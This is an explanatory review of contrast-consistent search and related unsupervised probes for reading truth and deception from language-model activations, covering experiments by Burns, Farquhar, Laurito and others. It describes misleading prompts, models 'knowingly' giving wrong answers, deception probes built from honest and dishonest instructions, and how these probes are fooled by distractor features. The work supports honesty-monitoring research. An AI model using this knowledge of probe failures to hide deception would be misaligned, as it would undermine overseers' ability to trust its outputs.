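The means exclude the sixth model, T0, because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Most of the four-point lead over calibrated zero-shot comes from T5, and on the other four models the lead averages less than two points. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points against 6.1. The supervised ceiling is 12.5 points higher, so the activations contained a good deal of usable information that CCS missed.

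The results include no baseline from probes with random weights, which would help show how impressive 71.2% is. The critique *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* calls the research direction promising but says that people often read too much into the experiments.

In the test closest to the original purpose, Burns and colleagues tried to make the models give wrong answers. They began each prompt with a series of questions with absurd answers, such as "What is the square root of banana?" with the answer "42", hoping that a model would imitate the errors even if it "knew" better. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

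The paper gives a reason to doubt that this result shows UnifiedQA keeping its knowledge while giving false answers. Prefixes with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the prefix was unusual rather than mainly because it imitated errors. The prefix made much less difference to the other models, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy even rose. CCS's robustness also depended on where the researchers took the activations. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The result above used the encoder, and with activations from the decoder, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

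Another test gives better evidence that CCS can find information missing from a model's output. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words, and put the candidate answer in the middle of the prompt, so the output at the last token should reveal little about it. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for a zero-shot method adapted to this set-up. Neither test involves a model trying to deceive anyone, and they say they knew of no existing set-up for testing that.

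### The rules of truth in the loss

The loss builds in two assumptions about truth. The consistency loss expresses the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence loss as the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false. By choosing these rules, the experimenters supply part of the concept of truth, much as Azaria and Mitchell did with their labels.

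Any property that belongs to exactly one text in every pair can satisfy these rules, not just truth, as later researchers proved formally. "What a person would answer" is one such property, at least for people who don't contradict themselves, so the human simulator that worried Christiano and colleagues could satisfy the rules as easily as the direct translator. CCS avoids training on mistaken labels, which would favour the simulator, but its loss doesn't favour the translator over the simulator.

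"Truth" also has a broad meaning in the datasets. According to a footnote in the paper, CCS needs only two mutually exclusive answers, which need not be "Yes" and "No". In two of the ten datasets, IMDB and Amazon, the task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative. In two others, it is to identify the topic of a text. In COPA, it is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, and in Story Cloze, to choose the more plausible ending to a story. For the review "I loved this movie", one text in the pair ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". It is true that the sentiment is positive, so this can be called a truth task, but choosing the answer that matches the tone of the review would pick out the same text every time.

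Burns and colleagues tested for narrow properties like this by training on one dataset and testing on the others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A preference for the word "positive" could not produce that result, and matching the tone of a review would help little in deciding whether one sentence implies another. A broader property such as "the answer fits the text before it" might still transfer, because most of the tasks ask for an answer that fits a given passage.

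Results on short factual statements make that explanation less likely. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) applied CCS to Llama 2 7B and got 99% accuracy on statements about city locations and on Spanish translations, which have no passage for the answer to fit. CCS could still be detecting likelihood there, since language models tend to assign higher probability to true sentences of these kinds.

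### How much the pairs do

Burns and colleagues also tried keeping the pairs and dropping the CCS loss. They computed the difference *z*⁺ − *z*⁻ for each question and applied two methods to these differences. The first used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most, then split the questions at zero along that direction. It reached 69.2%. The second, a relative of linear discriminant analysis that needs no labels, searched for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. It reached 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. In a second table in the paper, the two alternatives score 70.1% and 70.2%, which is closer to CCS.

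The two methods kept more than 90% of CCS's advantage over the 50% that guessing would give, so the pairs and mean subtraction account for most of that advantage. The experimenter writes two texts that are identical except for the answer, then removes the average effect of the answer word. Truth is one of the few things left that could systematically distinguish the texts, and a general-purpose method can often find it. Fry, Fallows and colleagues likewise showed in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that a different loss can produce a probe with weights very similar to those of CCS.

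It would be a mistake to infer that consistency doesn't matter. For a direction *w* of length one, let *X* = *w* · *z*⁺ and *Y* = *w* · *z*⁻ be the scores of the two texts in a pair. Principal component analysis chooses the *w* that maximises the variance of *X* − *Y*, which expands as follows:

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2Cov(*X*, *Y*)

After mean subtraction, *X* and *Y* both average zero, so the variances are averages of squares and the covariance is an average of products:

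Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*]

The two squared terms are large when scores are far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last term adds to the total when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, a pair with scores of 1 and 1 contributes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and a pair with scores of 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only 0.04. Principal component analysis therefore favors scores that are both extreme and opposed, although it has no explicit rule about negation. The discriminant method divides the spread within its two groups by the same variance, so it also favors opposed scores. Schouten and Bloem give a version of this decomposition and credit it to Belrose and colleagues.

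The variance can also be larger for a direction with more confident but less consistent scores. Suppose that along direction A, each text's scores have a variance of 1, and *Y* is always exactly −*X*. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Along direction B, each variance is 3, and *X* and *Y* are unrelated, so the total is 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. Principal component analysis would choose B, even though only A consistently gives the two answers opposite scores.

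Something like this seems to have happened in Llama 2 7B when Schouten and Bloem took activations at the full stop after the answer.

| Accuracy at the full stop (%) | Number comparisons | Cities | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top principal component | 56 | 51 | 53 |
| Best of the top five components | 94 | 97 | 92 |
| CCS (median of 30 runs) | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Consistency term only, −2E[*XY*] | 93 | 99 | 93 |

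The differences between activations contained the information, but in the second or fourth component. The last row shows the paper's own method, which subtracts the two variances and keeps only the last term of the decomposition. In the invented example, this would give A a value of 2 and B a value of 0. So the claim that the pairs account for nearly all of contrast-consistent search's performance fits the 2022 averages but fails for some datasets and token positions.

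Removing one half of the CCS loss at a time gave results that at first seem to contradict this. On five datasets where CCS works well, the confidence loss alone reached 81% to 100% accuracy, close to the full method, while the consistency loss alone reached only 60% to 70%. Changes that should have stopped the probe from giving 0.5 to everything helped little, with accuracies between 58% and 77%.

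Schouten and Bloem argue that along a direction where activations barely vary, the two probabilities in each pair sum to about one simply because both are close to 0.5. The consistency loss is therefore low both for such a direction and for one where large scores cancel. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, which often include the one the pairs were meant to isolate. The term −2E[*XY*] works better on its own because it is large only when the scores have opposite signs and are far from zero. They conclude that a direction's consistency matters relative to how much the activations vary along it. These experiments corrected the formula for consistency but left the logical rule behind it unchanged.

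The pairs can also fail to isolate truth. On COPA, CCS did little better than chance. Schouten and Bloem looked at which texts scored highest along the most contrast-consistent direction and found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. For example, the options after "The host served dinner to his guests" were that the guests went hungry and that they were gracious. These options differed in sentiment as well as plausibility, and sentiment was the stronger signal. The next most contrast-consistent direction predicted the labelled answer with 70% accuracy.

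### Knowledge about the answers

Burns and colleagues describe CCS as purely unsupervised, and its training loss does not use labels. But the experiments depended on knowledge about the answers, most obviously how often "Yes" and "No" were correct. Angsten and Hays (2023) pointed out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that mean subtraction removes part of the truth signal when one answer is correct more often than the other.

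Suppose the probe has found the right direction, and let *d* be the score of the "Yes" text minus the score of the "No" text before mean subtraction. A positive *d* then means that "Yes" is correct. Subtracting each group's average lowers every *d* by the average *d*, so the new values always average zero. The probe must therefore label some questions "Yes" and others "No", even if every correct answer is "Yes".

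| Correct answers | *d* before subtraction | Average | *d* after subtraction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, No, No | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0 | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 4 of 4 |
| Yes, No, No | 1.2, −0.4, −2.6 | −0.6 | 1.8, 0.2, −2.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes | 3, 2.5, 1.5, 1 | 2 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | 2 of 4 |

The numbers are invented, but Angsten and Hays's diagrams also lead to accuracies of 66.7% and 50% for the two unbalanced cases. In the last row, the probe separates questions where the truth signal is stronger than average from those where it is weaker, and no longer separates true from false.

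Angsten and Hays then unbalanced some of the original datasets by removing examples. On IMDB, accuracy and AUROC both declined considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, they declined considerably only from 10/90. Shifting only the cut-off would not have changed AUROC, so the probe's direction probably got worse too. Angsten and Hays were surprised by how well CCS worked on some of the unbalanced datasets. But if the question is whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic, we hope the answer is nearly always "No", and an experimenter would need labels to build a balanced set.

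Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, varied the share of correct solutions in a training set of maths problems for Llama 3.1 8B. With only correct solutions, CCS and principal component analysis did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did at least as well as with the balanced set. The argument about mean subtraction applies equally to both cases, so another factor must also affect the results.

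Their test on computer commands is closer to real use, because the task is to find rare malicious commands among safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. On Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on labelled number comparisons reached 0.87. Labels from an easy, unrelated task were more useful here than unlabelled examples of the task itself, though on the 8B model the same approach reached only 0.67.

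Sometimes the experimenter needs to know the correct answer to write the pair. A clear yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, but a news story can have one of four topics. For the topic datasets, Burns and colleagues paired the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one. If they had chosen both topics at random, many pairs would have contained two false texts, violating the rule that exactly one is true.

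The questions must also have definite answers. In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. They wanted extreme scores for the maths and intermediate scores for the politics. But in every unsupervised method they tested, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, so the scores for politics were about as extreme as those for maths. The confidence loss in CCS encourages this, since it rewards extreme probabilities on whatever the training set contains. It can't be the only cause, because methods without that loss had the same problem. Canavan and colleagues also concede that this mixture is not very realistic.

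The last choice is which end of the direction to call "true". For each test set, Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways and reported the higher one, which requires the test labels. A probe that was wrong on 75% of the questions would count as 75% accurate. The rule also raises the average score for pure guessing to about 52% with 400 test questions, but that gain is too small to explain the main results. Canavan and colleagues still use a similar rule, choosing whichever end gives the higher AUROC.

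Burns and colleagues proposed a way to fix the sign without labels. Suppose CCS puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" in opposite groups. One of them must be false, so "Paris is in France and Paris is in Japan" must be false, and whichever group contains this combined sentence is the false one. Joining the sentences with "or" should give a true sentence and identify the other group. The rule for "and" can fix the sign because, unlike the rules for negation, it no longer holds if "true" and "false" are swapped. The proposal works only if the model can evaluate the combined sentences and the probe still works on them. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS what they call "fully unsupervised". This removes the need for test labels, but the experimenter has added another rule about truth to the two in the loss.

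## Evidence that other features satisfy the same objective

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) works as a truth detector only if few other features in a language model satisfy its loss. Burns and colleagues thought this likely when they proposed the method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss alone doesn't favour truth over any other way of sorting the questions. They then wrote prompts on which CCS found something other than the intended answers.

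### Sixteen labellings with the same loss

Four questions are enough to illustrate the first proof. Suppose a probe can give each text any probability from 0 to 1. For each question, it gives either the "Yes" text or the "No" text a probability of 1 and gives the other 0. Each cell below shows *p*⁺, then *p*⁻.

| Question | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Does it mention an animal? | Coin tosses |
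|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in Japan? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Do fish have fur? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

In a cell with 1, 0, the consistency loss is (1 − (1 − 0))² = 0 and the confidence loss is min(1, 0)² = 0. In a cell with 0, 1, they are (0 − (1 − 1))² = 0 and min(0, 1)² = 0. Every column therefore has a total loss of zero, the lowest possible. CCS answers a question by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which returns the column's label for that question. Each of the four questions can have either pair of values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible columns, and the correct one has the same loss as the other fifteen. The same is true for any number of questions.

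The second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Any probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen yes-no labelling of the questions and has the same loss. Wherever the original probe disagrees with the labelling, the new probe replaces *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻. This requires a small correction to the loss, because the original loss counts only probabilities near 0 as confident and so changes slightly when a pair is reversed. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by using the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ in the confidence loss.

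Both theorems concern probes that could compute anything, but Burns and colleagues used linear probes. Mean subtraction excludes two of the sixteen labellings, because it prevents a probe from answering "Yes" to all four questions or "No" to all four. A linear probe can usually get arbitrarily close to zero loss on any of the other fourteen. For the answers Yes, No, No, No, it could give the "Yes" texts scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1 and the "No" texts the opposite scores. Both groups average zero, and multiplying the weights by 100 pushes every probability close to 0 or 1. For *n* questions, this is possible if the activations have at least 2*n* − 2 entries (six for four questions) and are not related in any way beyond what mean subtraction imposes. Activations typically have thousands of entries, so a linear probe trained on a few hundred questions can fit almost any labelling.

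Most of those labellings would be useless on new questions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove the rival probes exist, but not that CCS learns them or that a given type of probe can express them. What CCS learns depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the language model. Burns and colleagues had also made a claim about which features a language model is likely to contain, and there is little reason to expect a model to represent coin tosses. So the theorems show that the loss does not pick out truth, but whether CCS finds truth in practice is an empirical question.

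Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar probabilistic argument in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed always sum to one. They conclude that coherence cannot distinguish truth from "true and commonly believed". The identity is correct, but the other text in a contrast pair negates only the sentence, not "true and commonly believed". If a statement gives the correct answer to a long sum that nobody has worked out, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for that property should give both texts a probability near zero, which would make the consistency loss close to one. The CCS loss therefore penalises some of the alternatives they list, but not "what a certain person would answer", as long as that person always picks one of the two answers.

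### Low loss, high accuracy and many directions

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS on plain statements, pairing scientific facts and claims about companies with their negations. On LLaMA 30B, accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score when the experimenter reports the better of the two signs. Yet the loss was very low, between 0.002 and 0.004 for linear probes. A probe that gives every text the same probability *p* has a loss of *p*² + (2*p* − 1)², which is at least 0.2, reached at *p* = 0.4.

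They also tried small neural networks as probes. In two of the three layers, these gave systematically different values to affirmative and negated sentences, despite the normalisation meant to hide the difference. Subtracting each group's average makes the groups' average scores equal under a linear probe, so a linear probe cannot separate them completely. A non-linear probe can still use other differences between them. The linear probes must therefore have found something else. If the reported losses come from training pairs, the linear probes may have fitted an arbitrary labelling, since there were only 550 negated company statements.

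This failure does not always occur. Schouten and Bloem got near-perfect results on city locations from a middle layer, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann probed only late layers.

Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* compared the probes' loss on training questions and new ones, using UnifiedQA and GPT-J. On new questions, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, the value for constant guessing. The probes often gave both texts in a pair a high probability, or both a low one. They could still be accurate, because the prediction depends only on which text scores higher. Probabilities of 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" are badly inconsistent but still give the answer "Yes". Good accuracy on new questions is therefore no evidence that the probe obeys the rules of truth there.

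Collin Burns replied in the comments that he doesn't consider the difference between training and test data essential. CCS needs no labels, so researchers can always train it on the questions they want answered. But then they lose the useful check of testing it on held-out data. With few questions, CCS can reach a low training loss with almost any set of answers, including wrong ones.

Roger also measured the accuracy of untrained linear probes with random weights. On some easy datasets they averaged 75%, far more than choosing the better sign could explain. Burns agreed that future work should include this baseline. He added that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the error rate to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. Roger tested only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. In these datasets, true and false texts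 may differ so much that even a random direction picks up part of the difference.

In the same post, Roger tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by training 20 probes in sequence, each with a direction constrained to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% after the first probe and declined slightly over the rest. Roger describes the 20 probes as using completely different information, and infers that the model's "beliefs" may be hard to find among so many candidates.

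Burns answered that many directions may sort the statements in the same way, because many different planes can separate true and false texts if they form two well-separated clusters. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). Each of the three entries then classifies the texts perfectly. Their directions are at right angles, but they all carry the same information, and removing the single direction (1, 1, 1) makes the true and false activations identical. Roger had found something similar in the models. After he removed the direction from the average false text to the average true one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. A commenter reproduced this effect with artificial data, so it may be due more to geometry than to language models.

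Burns is right that 20 directions need not mean 20 concepts. The directions may also share more than one property, since the true answer to nearly every question in these datasets is also the one a well-informed person would give. Finding out would require comparing the probes on questions where those answers differ. A single probe trained on all of the datasets did about as well as separate probes, which is some evidence that CCS finds a property common to different tasks. Roger concludes that we still don't know whether that property corresponds to the model's beliefs.

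### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added another prominent feature to datasets to see what CCS would find. They used T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions), and Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. For each condition, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also tried principal component analysis and *k*-means, which divides data into clusters.

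In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review from IMDb and the claim that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". "Banana" was then added to the end of a random half of the prompts, and "Shed" to the end of the others. On Chinchilla, every unsupervised method fell to 50% accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews. Principal component analysis and *k*-means sorted the prompts by their last word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

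This is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. The word by itself can't tell them apart. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain the result by features that depend on a combination of words. Suppose one entry of the activation has these values:

| End of the text | Value |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
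| negative. Banana | −1 |
| positive. Shed | −1 |
| negative. Shed | 1 |

The "positive" and "negative" texts each average zero on this entry, so subtracting the averages changes nothing. Within each pair, the two values are opposite and equally large, which the CCS loss rewards. A probe along this entry gives one answer to every Banana review and the opposite answer to every Shed review.

The effect was less clear in other cases. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, and on DBpedia, a dataset about the topics of short texts, principal component analysis on Chinchilla still found mostly the correct answers. A real dataset also wouldn't end in "Banana", so the second experiment used a character's opinion instead. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews and adds that "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." After the review comes "Alice thinks it is positive"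 or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and the text ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect on Chinchilla and T5-11B, while several were needed on T5-FLAN-XXL.

In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues point out that their result fits two hypotheses equally well. The probes may detect what Alice believes, or only whether the two instances of "positive" or "negative" are the same word. The entry in the table above would do the latter if "Alice thinks it is positive" replaced "Banana" and "Alice thinks it is negative" replaced "Shed". The result therefore doesn't establish that the probes detect Alice's opinion, just as the results of Burns and colleagues didn't establish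 that their probes detected truth. If Alice instead said that she adored the film or walked out after ten minutes, there would be no repeated word to match, which would help to separate the two hypotheses.

The third experiment comes closer to this, since Alice never states an opinion about the text being classified. The task is to choose the topic of a short text from two options. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answers correctly except when the topic is a company, because she is an anti-capitalist and avoids saying "Company". Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on these texts and the correct answer on most of the other texts. Principal component analysis and *k*-means mostly gave the correct answer on both kinds of text. Matching words can't explain the CCS result, but the probes could be detecting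 either what Alice would say or what continues the pattern of the examples, and the second requires no representation of Alice's beliefs.

Both experiments with Alice also leave open what counts as "correct". Read literally, "I think it is positive" is true if the speaker thinks so, and the prompt has just stated that everyone copies Alice. In the topic task, the text ends by reporting that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2", which is true if she would say it. A probe that matches Alice's answers could therefore be tracking the truth of the text itself. Such a probe would be no more useful to someone who wants to know about the review or the topic, but this possibility weakens the claim that CCS found something other than truth, because that claim depends on how Farquhar and colleagues interpreted what the texts assert.

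This objection does not answer the main conceptual worry of Farquhar and colleagues. Representing the views of political groups, religions and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Each set of views can be as consistent under negation as the truth is, so adding more rules of logic to the loss may not exclude them. Burns had suggested that there might be only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and check one by one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about their paper, Varma (2024) suggested looking for differences in how models represent truth and other features.

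Results on other models are more favourable to CCS. Laurito and colleagues repeated the topic experiment on Mistral 7B and found no CCS probes that adopted Alice's answers about companies. Most were highly accurate, and principal component analysis reached 100% accuracy. They suspect the difference in model size explains this. Their appendix reports that when they asked Mistral 7B directly, its accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% if the examples included Alice's bias. In this experiment, unsupervised probes recovered the right answer from a model whose output was mostly wrong, which is what Burns and colleagues had hoped to show with their misleading prompts.

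### Prompt wording and agreement between methods

Farquhar and colleagues next tested prompts in which no character gives an opinion on the answer. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, and tried three natural prompts on Chinchilla. The first asked whether an answer was true or false. The second began with instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. Accuracy was lower with the first prompt, especially for principal component analysis and *k*-means. The differences were less systematic in the other two models.

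Laurito and colleagues found the TruthfulQA results on Mistral 7B too variable to interpret and considered many of the questions ambiguous. They got clearer results on CommonClaim, another dataset with many misleading statements.

| Accuracy on CommonClaim (%) | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Principal component analysis | 66 | 79 | 79 |
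| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected truth would not depend on such wording. The first row of the table shows that, at least for Mistral 7B, a supervised probe could read the answer equally well under all three prompts, so the instructions seem to have changed how prominent the information was rather than how much of it there was. This counts against the objection that a careful prompt might lead the model to process the question better and so give the method more truth to detect.

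When Roger added phrases such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, while supervised probes were unaffected. CCS did better eight layers earlier. He suggests that the last layer mainly keeps information useful for predicting the next token.

In their fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the predictions of CCS with those of principal component analysis. Two methods that are each 80% accurate and make unrelated errors should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case they examined, the two methods agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts. They take this as support for Emmons's view that the consistency rule has little effect. But both methods use the same activations, so they should tend to fail on the same questions, those the model processes badly. Principal component analysis also implicitly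 rewards opposed scores, so its agreement with CCS is weak evidence that consistency is unimportant.

### Removing the distraction

To keep prominent features from misleading the probe, Laurito and colleagues first try to remove them without using labels. They average the two activations in each pair. One text in every pair is true and the other false, so the truth feature should cancel out, while anything the texts share, such as the word "Banana", remains. They then use a clustering algorithm to group similar averages. Finally, they subtract the average "positive" and "negative" activations within each group, instead of across the whole dataset, and rescale.

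In the invented example, the entry averages 1 for "positive" texts and −1 for "negative" texts within the Banana group. Subtracting these averages leaves zero for every text, and the same happens in the Shed group, so the probe can no longer use the entry. Information about truth remains because each group contains both positive and negative reviews.

| Accuracy on Mistral 7B (%) | CCS | CCS with clusters | Principal component analysis | The same with clusters | Logistic regression with labels |
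|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words at the end | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The method usually helped on five other models too, though on Phi-2 it made CCS worse in the experiment with Alice. In that experiment, most of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral 7B performed at chance on the reviews, but only a few of them tracked Alice's opinion, so a probe's failure to find truth did not mean it had found her opinion instead.

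Cluster normalisation did not change the effect of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues say that it can't distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge the model attributes to a simulated character, and their description of the method explains why. Alice's stated opinion was random, so within the group of prompts where she says "positive", the feature for agreeing with her has the same value for every "positive" text, and subtracting the group's average removes it. When Alice is biased against companies, her answer within the group of company texts is always the opposite of the correct one. Because the correct answer is sometimes the first choice and sometimes the second, the features for her answer and for truth both average zero in that group, and subtraction leaves them intact. A real person's opinions about real questions would resemble this second case, since they depend on the questions.

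Tests on newer models suggest that the problem also affects other methods. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, and altered one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two. They also tried cluster normalisation, but not on every dataset, and didn't think it changed their conclusions.

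Their test with political statements is harder to dismiss as artificial. Each statement came from a fact-checking website and had uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political stance. Even with a prompt for factual correctness, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched stance more closely than accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components. A probe trained on labelled number comparisons also failed, so the CCS loss can't be the only cause. The 8B model's limited knowledge of politicians' claims may partly explain the low accuracy, but not why the answers matched stance.

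Label-free methods can fail to find a concept that isn't prominent to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested one such method, which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. The task was to pick the better of two poems, which the experimenters had secretly defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, which was almost inevitable because nothing in the prompt revealed the preference. The example shows that such methods rely on the model already using the experimenter's concept to sort the examples.

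Schouten and Bloem developed a method for checking how many features a set of pairs contains. It scores and ranks directions by how strongly each separates the texts within pairs. On Amazon reviews, one direction stood out. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, no single direction did, and CCS accuracy varied with the random starting weights, averaging 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points across 30 runs. Experimenters can use the method to detect when pairs don't isolate a single feature, but not to establish that a dominant feature is truth, because "Banana" could dominate in the same way.

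*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* applied CCS to 16 models, using pairs of harmful and safe statements, some of which differed only by the word "not". As another check, it replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which worsened the scores of models that had previously separated the two kinds well. This is some evidence that those models' probes responded to the meaning of "not" and not only to an extra word. But the safe statements are also the socially acceptable ones, so a probe that detects acceptability could produce the same result.

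*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases, and that probing can identify only concepts that researchers were already looking for. In at least one exception, Schouten and Bloem used contrast pairs and found an unintended sentiment signal in COPA. They hadn't chosen sentiment for the experiment, but they could identify it only because they already had the concept.

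## How instructions to be honest or dishonest define a deception probe

Whether someone deceives depends on what they are trying to do, so a collection of true and false statements isn't enough to train a deception probe. The experimenter needs a model that deceives in some examples and not in others. The simplest way to get this is to instruct the model to be honest in half of the examples and dishonest in the other half. The experimenter then trains the probe to tell the halves apart.

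### The instruction pair

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical pair of examples. The system prompt, a text that sets the model's role before the conversation begins, is "You are an honest AI assistant" in one and "You are a deceptive AI assistant" in the other. The user then asks for a fact, and the response is identical in both. The experimenters insert this response, so the model processes it as its own without having chosen it. They take activations only from the response, which is 7 of the 56 tokens, because the two system prompts would be trivial to tell apart as text.

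Leaving out the system prompt's own activations doesn't remove its influence. Each activation in the response can draw on everything before it, and the two texts differ only in the instruction. If *h*(honest, *x*) and *h*(dishonest, *x*) are the activations at the same point in the same response *x*, the probe learns whatever is regular in

*d*(*x*) = *h*(dishonest, *x*) − *h*(honest, *x*)

The label records whether the model was instructed to be honest or dishonest. Calling the dishonest label "deceptive" assumes that the instruction puts the model into a deceptive state, and that the probe detects this state rather than some other effect of the instruction.

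The training responses need not be lies. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the standard recipe uses true scientific facts from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, so the model outputs a true statement even when told to be dishonest. Experimenters usually ignore the activations of the last five tokens. At "The blue whale is the", for example, the sentence could still end with "largest" or "smallest". *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) justifies this choice by noting that an unfinished fact could still be completed honestly or deceptively. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) says instead that it prevents the probe from detecting whether the statement is true. That reason is weaker, because every statement appears under both instructions, so its truth alone couldn't predict the label anyway. If the probe picks up anything about lying, it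 picks up the model's preparation to lie, even though the model then outputs a true statement.

### From honesty to strategic deception

The method comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), in which Zou, Phan and colleagues looked for directions that correspond to what a model is doing throughout a response, such as being honest. They computed the difference between the activations under the honest and dishonest instructions at each token, reversed the sign of every other difference, and took the first principal component as the direction.

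The reversal matters because principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most around their average. Suppose four differences are (2, 0.3), (2, 0.3), (2, −0.3) and (2, −0.3), and the first entry reflects the instruction. That entry never varies, so the direction it finds would follow the second entry. Reversing every other difference gives (2, 0.3), (−2, −0.3), (2, −0.3) and (−2, 0.3), and the first entry now varies most.

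The instruction given to the model serves as a label, since it sorts every activation into one of two groups, honest or dishonest. Zou and colleagues still call the procedure "fully unsupervised" because the texts they use have no labels for the behaviour in question.

Zou and colleagues also call a model dishonest when its most likely answer differs from the one a probe picks. On TruthfulQA, directions extracted from question-and-answer examples averaged up to 60.7% accuracy on three LLaMA 2 chat models, while the standard method, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, averaged 32.3%. They attribute much of the gap to cases in which the model "knowingly" gives a wrong answer, and call this dishonesty. But the model has no instruction to be honest or dishonest and nobody to mislead, and it could favour a popular misconception simply because it is common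 in text.

One demonstration of their lie detector involves a student who has thrown out a teacher's gradebook and must report a grade. The model is asked what the student would say if they had to avoid a bad grade. It answers that it would claim a B+ and adds that this is a lie. The user isn't deceived, so a high score on this answer could reflect talking about a lie as easily as telling one.

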